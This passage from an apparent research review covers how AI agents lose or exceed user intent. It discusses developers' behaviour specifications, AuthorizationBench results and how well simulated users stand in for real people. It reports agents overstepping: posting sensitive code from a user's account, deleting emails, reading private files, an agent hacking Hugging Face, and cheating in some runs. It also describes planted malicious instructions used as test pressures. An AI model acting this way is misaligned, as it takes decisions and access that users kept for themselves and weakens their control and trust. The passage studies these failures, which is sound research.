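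Ordinary test scores can hide this. Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the scores of the two models that had windows of about a million tokens and compacted regularly. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the files don't record what the user told it not to do. Logs of real coding sessions show the same imbalance. But the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't explain it.

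### Telling damage, distortion and forgetting apart

Suppose the accountant also tells the agent not to change last year's entries, but some change anyway. The agent may have altered an amount by mistake while splitting the ledger, which is damage in execution. An orchestrator may have told an executor to correct every entry, which is distortion in passing on. Or a summary may have dropped that instruction, which is forgetting. The accountant sees the same wrong ledger in each case, but needs different evidence to identify each cause.

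| Loss | Where the user's condition remains | What would reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in execution | In the context of the agent doing the work | Comparing the edited ledger with the original |
| Distortion in passing on | In the orchestrator's context, but not the executor's | Comparing the orchestrator's message with the user's request |
| Forgetting | In a saved copy of the conversation, if there is one | Comparing the summary with the user's earlier messages |

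Repeating the condition can help an agent that has forgotten it, but does little for one that remembers it and makes a mistake in the work. The losses can also combine. If compaction removes the condition from the orchestrator's context, the executor will get the wrong request even if the orchestrator passes on everything it still has.

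## Developers' rules for acting on a user's behalf, and tests of whether agents keep to them

An agent can have the user's whole request in its context and still do something the user never authorised. Calling that a mistake requires a standard for how the agent should have read the request. Model developers publish such standards, and researchers have started to test whether agents stay within what users permit.

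OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions and therefore need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

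### Follow the words or infer the wish

An agent that does exactly what the user typed is predictable, but people leave so much out of their requests that it could book a steakhouse for a vegan who didn't mention their diet. An agent that infers what the user wants can avoid such mistakes, but the user can't see its guesses and may discover a wrong one only from the result.

OpenAI rejects two extremes in a passage of its new Model Spec, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't foresee, where they most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own.

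OpenAI says the model should be open about what it infers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers who once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take that preference into account, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

This suits advice, because the user reads the assumption before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted by the time the user sees it. It also matters whether the agent infers a restriction or a permission. If it wrongly assumes a restriction, such as that the user avoids meat, it usually does less than it could have, while if it wrongly assumes a permission, such as that the user would happily pay for a membership, it may do something hard to undo. There is a good case for letting agents infer restrictions freely, but permissions only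 when they are clear.

OpenAI covers part of this with guidance on side effects. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the model should weigh finishing the job quickly and well against avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, avoiding bad surprises, and preferring steps that the user can reverse. In October OpenAI changed this guidance from a fixed rule to a default that users can explicitly override. thezvi regrets the change, but welcomes a new rule that the model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

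### A peanut allergy and an angry email

One example in the new Spec shows how each approach can go wrong. A user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby if it costs less than $20. The user has never told the model about their severe peanut allergy, but the context happens to include an old order confirmation from a different restaurant in which they mentioned it.

An agent that reads the request literally places an order that meets every stated condition but could put the user in hospital. An agent that relies on inference places the order with a note about the allergy. OpenAI marks this as wrong too, because the agent has passed on health information that the user gave to someone else. In the recommended reply, the agent names a restaurant, mentions the earlier note and asks whether to add one to this order.

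thezvi finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with a severe allergy would order it. That oddity is arguably a further reason to ask. The user may be ordering for someone else, in which case the note would be false, or may not know what is in the dish. thezvi's wider complaint is harder to answer. Many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with difficult cases.

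A more difficult case is when a user tells an agent to send an angry email and the agent predicts that the user will regret it. Under the Spec, the agent can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. An agent that quietly saved the email as a draft would be overruling the user, even if its prediction were right for most users.

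### When a later message overrides an earlier one

The Spec also has a rule for users who change their minds. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) explained that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if it contradicts or overrides the earlier one, or makes it irrelevant. When the model can't tell whether the user is following up or changing the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. The restaurant user would still get vegan food after moving the search to Brooklyn. The experiments with changing requests show that models often fail to apply this rule.

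Instructions about future instructions are harder to follow. In an example that thezvi discusses, a user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later writes only "order me a lava cake", the model should check first, but it should place the order if the user writes "order me a lava cake even though I told you not to". thezvi would like users to be able to set restrictions that are harder for them to override later.

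In the inbox test, the user wrote "don't act until I tell you to" and later "continue". The second message doesn't mention the first, so an agent that followed the lava cake example would ask before deleting anything. It can do that only if the earlier message is still in its context after compaction.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind a request, and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. It also expects Claude to act like a conscientious professional and stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do. Anthropic says that stopping for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

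These aims are close to OpenAI's, and both companies would probably want the same answer about the peanuts, but their methods differ. thezvi describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

OpenAI defends explicit rules by arguing that they let outsiders tell a fault from intended behaviour, and that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs a model should make. But it concedes that rules will never cover everything. As agents become more autonomous, it expects trust to depend increasingly on broader skills, such as respecting the limits of their autonomy and keeping track of intent over time. So in practice, both companies rely on the model's judgement about where a user's permission ends.

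### What developers report from their own tests

According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. In March, OpenAI had given several reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

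*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios for tracking how closely models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. The scenarios cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better and regards most of the improvement as genuine, though a small part comes from judging older models against policies that OpenAI wrote later. With so few examples per rule, the suite is better suited to finding rules that a model has misunderstood than to estimating how often an agent will exceed its authority during a long task.

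An agent also seriously overstepped its authority in at least one test. According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows that an agent can break into another organisation's systems while pursuing an assigned goal, but not how often agents exceed their authority in more ordinary ways.

### Writing down what the user authorised

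AuthorizationBench is a test designed to measure this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe each task with an "authorization contract" (this is a different team from the one behind IntentFlux). The contract has three parts:

A = (I, C, O)

Here I is the user's instruction, C is a list of outcomes that count as completing the task, and O is a list of actions outside the user's authorisation. A run completes the task if the agent achieves anything in C, and oversteps if the agent does anything in O. The two are judged separately, so an agent can complete the task and still overstep.

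In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. It completes the task, but the user did not authorise it to post anything.

The researchers used social media, forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers to find 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They then produced 242 variations of these by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, which gave 286 tasks in fields such as travel, finance and healthcare.

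Each task runs in a mock environment that doesn't block the unauthorised action. The agent can always complete the task without overstepping. It can also contact a simulated user, who answers questions but never volunteers a warning.

### One run in five

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and supplies its tools and standing instructions. They ran each combination once on every task, for a total of 6,864 runs.

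The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also depended on the harness, at about 14% in two of them and 19% in Anthropic's.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model overstepped. The first two columns of figures cover all the tasks, and the last two cover 87 matched pairs of tasks that differ in the kind of pressure on the agent.

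| Model | Low effort | High effort | Malicious instruction | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 21.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 28.7 |
| All four | 19.3 | 19.1 | 17.6 | 23.5 |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, but in each of the three harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less with more reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both changes pass a standard significance test, although the test overstates the certainty because it treats runs of the same task in different harnesses as independent. More reasoning could help an agent either notice a boundary or find a reason to cross it.

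The agents overstepped their scope about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in runs they didn't (about 20%). In one failed run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from a workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps without finding an answer. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found a wider spread among models. The eight it tested kept to a stated scope in 34% to 87% of runs on security tasks that they could complete only by breaking it.

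Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. An agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. The figure would be about 47% if the rate for a single run was again near 19% and the runs were independent. Most overstepping therefore seems to happen fairly consistently in particular situations rather than at random. A user can't count on a second attempt going better, though a developer could find many of these situations in advance.

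Every task in Zhang and colleagues' test contains something that tempts or pushes the agent to overstep, and 118 of the 286 contain an outright attack. The test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Logs of real coding sessions are a better guide to how often agents overstep in everyday work.

### Ordinary pressures and malicious instructions

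A malicious instruction is text planted where the agent will read it, such as a fake policy or a direct command. An ordinary pressure involves no attacker. For example, the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague without authority may call an extra action urgent. Some of the pressures resemble the ways user intent was lost in earlier experiments, such as an expired instruction that still appears to apply, or a large amount of material that pushes an early condition out of view.

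Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), and this held for all four models. One reason may be that developers have worked for years on teaching models to resist planted commands. A shortcut or an unrequested extra doesn't resemble an attack, and taking it may even look like good service.

The result shows that an agent can exceed its authority without anyone trying to trick it. Attacks could still be the greater danger, because the size of the difference depends on how persuasive the tested attacks were, and a determined attacker would try many versions and keep the ones that worked.

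### Why count an action that did no harm?

Zhang and colleagues open with an example in which a user, Emily, asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional messages. Emily has lost nothing she needed. The agent would pass most safety tests, because they check for harm such as lost data or leaked secrets.

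The researchers count it as a failure because Emily had kept the decision for herself. They argue that such an action weakens her control over the agent and her trust in it, whatever the outcome. It can also leave her answerable for something she didn't choose, which matters most at work. This has some support from Pochampally and others, who found regret among users whose agents had succeeded but overstepped.

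In practical terms, the agent was also only guessing that Emily would never need those messages, and the next promotion might contain a ticket or a refund code. Users don't have to check every action if they can rely on an agent to stay within its scope, but if they can rely on it only to avoid obvious harm, they have to trust its idea of what is harmful.

This view is weak because it treats all oversteps alike. In one of the harmless examples, an agent adds an unrequested reaction to the user's own pull request (a proposed change to a program). Few users would mind, and many would prefer it to being asked first. The overall rate gives this the same weight as deleting files, so a user choosing between two agents can't use it to find out which one oversteps more seriously.

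The agents were at most slightly more careful when more was at stake. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant overall, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear one.

Zhang and colleagues add that 36.6% of the overstepping consisted of harmless actions, which a test of harm alone would have missed. That share mostly reflects how they built the benchmark, because 35% of its tasks were harmless, so it is not an estimate of how common harmless overstepping is in real use.

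### Who decided where the boundary was?

Each boundary comes from a documented case in which someone had objected to what an agent did. The boundaries therefore have some basis outside the laboratory, but they overrepresent cases that people found worth reporting. GLM 5.3 wrote the contracts and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them, and both were also among the models tested. Helping to define the boundaries was evidently no great advantage, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least but GLM 5.3 overstepped most.

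Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks, checking whether they were plausible, matched the original cases and did not reveal the boundary. One judged all 35 well designed, and the other judged 33 well designed. They did not test whether other people, reading only the instruction, would set the same boundary.

That gap matters because the instructions in some of the tasks are deliberately vague. If an instruction leaves its limits unclear, an agent may cross a limit that is stated only in the contract. Some of the 19.2% may therefore be defensible readings of an ambiguous request. The agent could still have asked for clarification, and OpenAI's rules would favour asking if the action was hard to reverse.

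Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each agent had overstepped. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the two agreed on 97. In one of the three disagreements, the user had asked the AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this went beyond sending dates. Claude treated the extra details as useful context, and the contract listed only a much larger disclosure, of things like unreleased recordings and access codes.

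The contracts can also miss violations. If an agent takes an unauthorised action that isn't on the list, it counts as staying in scope, which lowers the measured violation rate. The runs were also short, at no more than 35 steps and about five minutes, so the test can't show whether agents still keep to a condition after hours of work and several rounds of compaction.

### Agents that asked the user

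In 31.8% of runs, the agent contacted the user before completing the task. The agent overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work. The odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs where the agent had contacted the user.

The agents decided for themselves when to ask, so the results don't show that asking prevents overstepping. Some tasks have a boundary that is easy to notice, and an agent that notices it may both ask about it and respect it, but might have respected it without asking. The adjustment doesn't remove this problem, because tasks in the same field can differ widely in how visible the boundary is.

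Asking does not seem to be the main thing keeping agents in scope. GLM 5.3 asked in 30% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8%, yet GLM 5.3 overstepped more. With extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 asked more often and also overstepped more often.

The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent asked nothing until after its first unauthorised action. Nearly all of these questions still count as consultation, even though they came too late to prevent that action.

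Moving these runs into the group that didn't ask in time changes the rates to about 5% and 25%. Asking then looks far more effective, but neither pair of rates measures how much it helps. The new comparison is biased in favour of asking, because an agent that oversteps at its first action had no chance to ask beforehand and is always counted in the other group.

The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It replied every time an agent contacted it, however often, and refused every action on the contract's list. A real user might be asleep, or might approve the tenth request without reading it. Researchers would need to make some agents ask and prevent others from asking on the same tasks to test whether asking keeps agents in scope. Trials that train models to ask come closer to such a test.

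## How well simulated users stand in for real people

Like the authorisation tests, most of the controlled experiments so far depend on an unusually reliable simulated user. Where the simulated user behaves differently from real people, the measured losses may be too large or too small.

### Where simulated users differ from people

The table shows how each difference probably affects the losses measured in conversation.

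| Typical simulated user | Real people | The measured loss is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Has the full answer from the start | May not know or may not have decided | Too small |
| Reveals one fact per turn | Say more at the start and repeat themselves | Too large |
| Never misstates a fact | Misremember and use the wrong names | Too small |
| Never gives up | Lose patience and leave | Too small |
| Seldom objects to a wrong assumption | Often say that it is wrong | Too large |

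A simulator that has the full answer can respond to any question, but it may also reveal the answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which simulated searchers and pupils showed a "curse of knowledge": they couldn't ignore information that a real person in their place wouldn't have.

The second row applies to sharded instructions, where the first of five pieces carries about a fifth of the request. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that in real conversations of up to six turns, people covered 56% of what they wanted in their first message. A third of people's messages only repeated something they had already said, which probably helps a model keep track of it. But when GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the user and chose how much to say, they revealed even more at the start than people do. That makes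 the model's task easier than it is with real people, so whether a simulation overstates or understates the difficulty depends on the simulator.

Giving up matters because the sharded experiment scores each conversation by its best answer. A person who leaves after two wrong answers never sees a right one that would have come later. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users are also easier to please than people and give more positive feedback. If the simulator also grades the conversation, the model will look better than it is.

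### The same tasks with people and with simulators

The most direct check is to give people and simulators the same tasks and the same agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders in a mock database. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% at best.

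The simulators supplied details early and stayed polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to try another approach without complaint.

τ-bench counts a success when the final database matches the expected one, and people often disagreed with that verdict. They judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the check failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. The 63.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people got what they wanted, although the comparison between people and simulators still holds, since the same check scored both.

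*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap on average. It used 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks GPT-4o never completed for a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The simulated average is therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less. But it succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer can't reveal.

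The errors were larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Chance explains part of this, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the same five simulated runs that they then compared with the human results. If the agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer.

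The agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many published differences between agents are smaller than these 8.9 points. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users, which supports the view that simulated users make too few mistakes.

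### Training a model to be the user

Developers train general-purpose models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly for playing someone who needs help. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to play the user instead. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user was trying to do. They then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, or to end the conversation where the user had ended it.

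The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o prompted to act as a user. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Rated as human writing by an AI detector | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did | 1 | 64 | – |
| Stays in the role of user | 39 | 94 | – |
| Keeps to its request when offered something else | 71 | 95 | – |

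To test whether a simulator stays in role, Naous and colleagues had it ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the simulated user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer about 60% of the time, although a person who knew the answer would have had no reason to ask.

Naous and colleagues next ran 65 arithmetic and programming tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic. However, UserLM-8b revealed about 76% of the information in the original request, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it much more often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. The assistant may therefore have had no way to solve the task correctly in some conversations with UserLM-8b.

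Zhou and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their customer-service test, where the agent did worse with UserLM-8b than with people. They blame the model's weak role-playing, since it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that makes an assistant fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic, and without results from people on the same 65 tasks, we can't tell which score is closer to how the assistant would do with real users.

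### Do simulators rank assistants as people would?

A simulator can differ from people in many ways and still show which assistant they would prefer. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models, either solving mathematics problems with the model as tutor or writing a document such as an email. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored those conversations.

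Spearman's correlation measures agreement. It is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of an individual user, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The profile also shortened the average tutoring message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real people. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as one with a person.

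These correlations may overstate how well the method works, because Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. A developer testing a new assistant would have no such conversation. Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low, so a simulator that raised every assistant's score by two points would still correlate perfectly with people. The correlations are therefore reasonable evidence for comparing assistants but weak evidence of how well any of them serves people. People didn't agree closely with one another either. When two of them wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of cases.

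### Rebuilding users from recorded coding sessions

A simulated user can be based on a particular person using recordings of their sessions. Resending the person's old messages doesn't work, because a new agent may do something different than the original one did. For example, a complaint that the agent saved a change too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from 11,260 recorded sessions and kept 109 that could be reconstructed and scored. After each of the agent's turns, a simulator decides whether to say something, based on what the original user wanted and when that user stepped in. A judge model then checks the finished code against a fixed list of goals. The paper also counts corrections, scoring an explicit correction as 1 and a hint as 0.2.

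Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task, the fewest of seven models. MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.17. Across the models, pass rate and corrections per task had a correlation of −0.92. This partly follows from the design, since the simulator corrects the agent when the work goes wrong and weaker agents get more wrong. The counts are still useful because a pass rate leaves out how much correction an agent needs. They don't show how many corrections an ordinary session takes, because fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions became tasks, and the selection favoured public projects with clear goals.

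Four annotators compared real and simulated versions of the same session and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This tests whether the simulated user is believable, but a believable simulated user can still accept mistakes that a real user would object to.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested how faithfully simulators stand in for real users, using 89 recorded sessions. The paper's own simulator works from a list of what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. Each session was replayed with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. With a faithful simulator, the second agent should finish more of the work with fewer messages. The second agent did better in 66.3% of comparisons with the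 paper's simulator, where chance would give 50%. With Wu and colleagues' simulator it did better in 55.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. In 96% of its replays, Wu and colleagues' simulator let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in.

In 52% of its replays, Kim and colleagues' simulator asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. A judge model also rated how closely the simulator's replies matched what the real user had written, on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulator scored 53 for single replies and 45 for three in a row, as its earlier messages began to move the conversation away from the recording.

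They then replayed the sessions of 16 developers and showed them the results. The developers marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found their simulated self too formal or wordy, and three said it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents after reading the replays. These results are encouraging, but the replays lasted at most three turns, and it is easier for developers to recognise a message as plausible than to confirm that they would have sent it.

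How a user states the request may also change which agent does best. In a separate comparison of five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 26 tasks with detailed opening requests and third on the 32 with brief ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third on the detailed requests and first on the brief ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so the order could easily change in another run.

### Letting communication go wrong

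*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) builds several of the missing human failings into the simulated user. Each conversation starts with a request that has a fault in the user's stated goal, a mistaken assumption, a particular value or the wording. Two judge models must independently agree on how the request differs from what the user wants. The researchers then run both versions of the task to confirm that the fault changes the correct result or, if only the wording is odd, that the result stays the same.

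The simulated user also has limited patience. Each question from the agent uses some of it, and a wrong proposal uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. A question can also prompt the user to reconsider without telling the agent in full what changed. For example, a user asked about the colour of a jacket might decide they would prefer a different one and answer only what the agent asked.

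The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed in three settings.

| Approach | Online shopping | Shop customer service | Airline customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Simple prompt to ask | 55 | 68 | 55 |
| Best of ten methods | 58 | 72 | 59 |

Asking the user questions helped most in customer service for a shop and only a little in online shopping. One of the ten methods completed 46% of the shopping tasks, fewer than an agent that never asked. An experiment with a user who never tires or changes their mind would miss some of the harm that asking can do.

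Zhang and colleagues took the faults from theories of communication and chose how often they occur. They also gave the users five personalities, which judge models could usually distinguish using only the messages, though this doesn't show that the personalities are realistic. To see whether such faults happen in practice, they examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% contained some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. This figure excludes the sessions on which the judges disagreed, which may well be the least clear ones.

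### Cause and frequency

Simulation lets researchers change one thing about a conversation and keep the rest fixed. If a model does worse when a simulated user proposes a change and then withdraws it than when the same user asks neutral questions, the withdrawn proposal caused the difference, at least for users who behave like the simulated one. Comparing a conversation with a single message supports a slightly weaker inference, because only the conversation has a simulated user who might garble the request. In the sharded experiment, such errors were far too rare to explain the loss.

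Experiments with simulated users don't show how often such losses occur in real use, because the experimenter decides how often the simulated user changes their mind. Suppose a change of mind lowers a model's success rate by 20 percentage points. The overall success rate then falls by one point if people change their minds in 5% of conversations, and by ten points if they do so in half. An experiment can estimate the 20-point drop, but how often people change their minds has to come from records of what they type.

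## Logs of real conversations and coding sessions

Three large studies draw on records of what real users type. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses ordinary chats with Claude. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the moments in such sessions when the programmer objected.

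### How people phrase their requests

Shao and colleagues studied a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. They wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic had a language model answer the questions through Clio, its tool for studying conversations while keeping them private. The researchers never read the conversations and received only totals for groups of similar ones. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, so it mostly covers people who wanted text or advice, not people who gave an agent a task.

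One question asked how specific the user's language was, from 1 (vague goals with minimal detail) to 6 (precise language with explicit criteria for success). (The paper's main text describes a five-point scale, but the question itself has six points.) The average was 2.74 and the most common score was 2. Under the instructions given to the model, even a 3 means that key conditions are still missing. Users also tended to ask for everything at once, and 41% of conversations were at the lowest level on a scale of how far the user broke the work into steps.

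The model also classed 81.5% of users as blunt, meaning they typed bare requests or short commands and didn't acknowledge the replies. It classed only 5.6% as polite, so the courteous customers in many simulations are unlike most people who use Claude.

People with more at stake had longer conversations. The model rated each task by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns at the lowest level and 12.4 at the highest, which includes legal filings and contracts. Specificity rose by only 21%, and users were only slightly more likely to reveal their requirements gradually. Much of the extra length may have gone into working on the output, since the share of users who accepted Claude's text as is fell from 21% to 13%. But high-stakes tasks may just be bigger, which would make conversations longer even if users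 took no extra care.

Changes of mind are easier to find in the coding sessions. Baumann and colleagues had a model sort sessions by the user's main pattern of behaviour. "Mind changers" revised the overall goal partway through. In the first release, from April 2026, they accounted for 5% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 10% of the others. One first wanted to hide a command in a program, then decided to remove it. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal but repeatedly corrected how the agent pursued it.

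These rates probably understate how often requests change. A user who changes one detail, as the simulated users in the experiments do, may not count as a mind changer, and small revisions must be more common than reversals of the whole goal. The labels are also rough, since the model agreed with human judges on 69 of 100 sessions.

### Friction in half of all chats

Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They define friction as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, including misunderstandings, wrong answers and rounds of clarification. Even a sensible question from the model can count, so the figure may include conversations that went well.

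They illustrate the label with an exchange from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A user asked for a comic video script that answers the web's most asked questions, "but it's the NK." The request was ambiguous, but the model didn't ask what "NK" meant and wrote a script about North Korea. The user replied, "NK as in Night King", a villain in the television series *Game of Thrones*, and the model wrote a new script about him.

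This combination of a vague request and a wrong guess was the most common source of friction, occurring in 42.0% of the conversations that had any. In another 38.6%, the friction started with the model, mainly because it couldn't do what the user wanted or made something up. In the remaining 19.4%, it started with the user, nearly always because the request left something out. Vague requests therefore contributed to friction in about 61% of the conversations that had any, or 30% of all conversations.

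The model also labeled whether the friction was productive, for example by leading to a clearer request or a better result. It labeled the Night King exchange productive. Friction was both common and often productive in a third of the topics, including software debugging, music and brand design. These topics contained 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences, somewhat more than their share. In this kind of work, an unsatisfactory first attempt may be a normal way for users to find out what they want.

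### Which repairs work

Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In 49.7%, they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing. Shao and colleagues count only these two responses as repairs. Users repeated or reworded the request in 22.3% and started again within the same chat in 0.8%.

Direct corrections led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time, and checking for a misunderstanding, such as by asking a question, did so 67.1% of the time. The most successful specific moves were challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%), asking for a simpler output (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording did less well, with unproductive friction in 19.8% of cases when users only changed the language of a request and 40.4% when they removed an image and tried again.

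Users should probably explain what is wrong instead of rephrasing, but the figures don't establish this, because the choice of repair depends on the problem. A user can correct a factual error only if they know the right answer, whereas someone who keeps rewording a request may have no idea why it fails. If the model can't read a file, no wording will help. The measure also favours some moves, such as asking questions, by definition, because it counts friction that leads to clarification as productive.

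All these figures depend on automated labels that the researchers barely tested. They developed each question on ten WildChat conversations. The model's answers initially matched their own 56% of the time, and they revised the wording until every answer matched on those same ten. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. They then tried the questions on 10,000 more conversations, but only to check that the answers were spread over the available categories. Privacy rules prevented them from checking any labels against the Claude.ai conversations.

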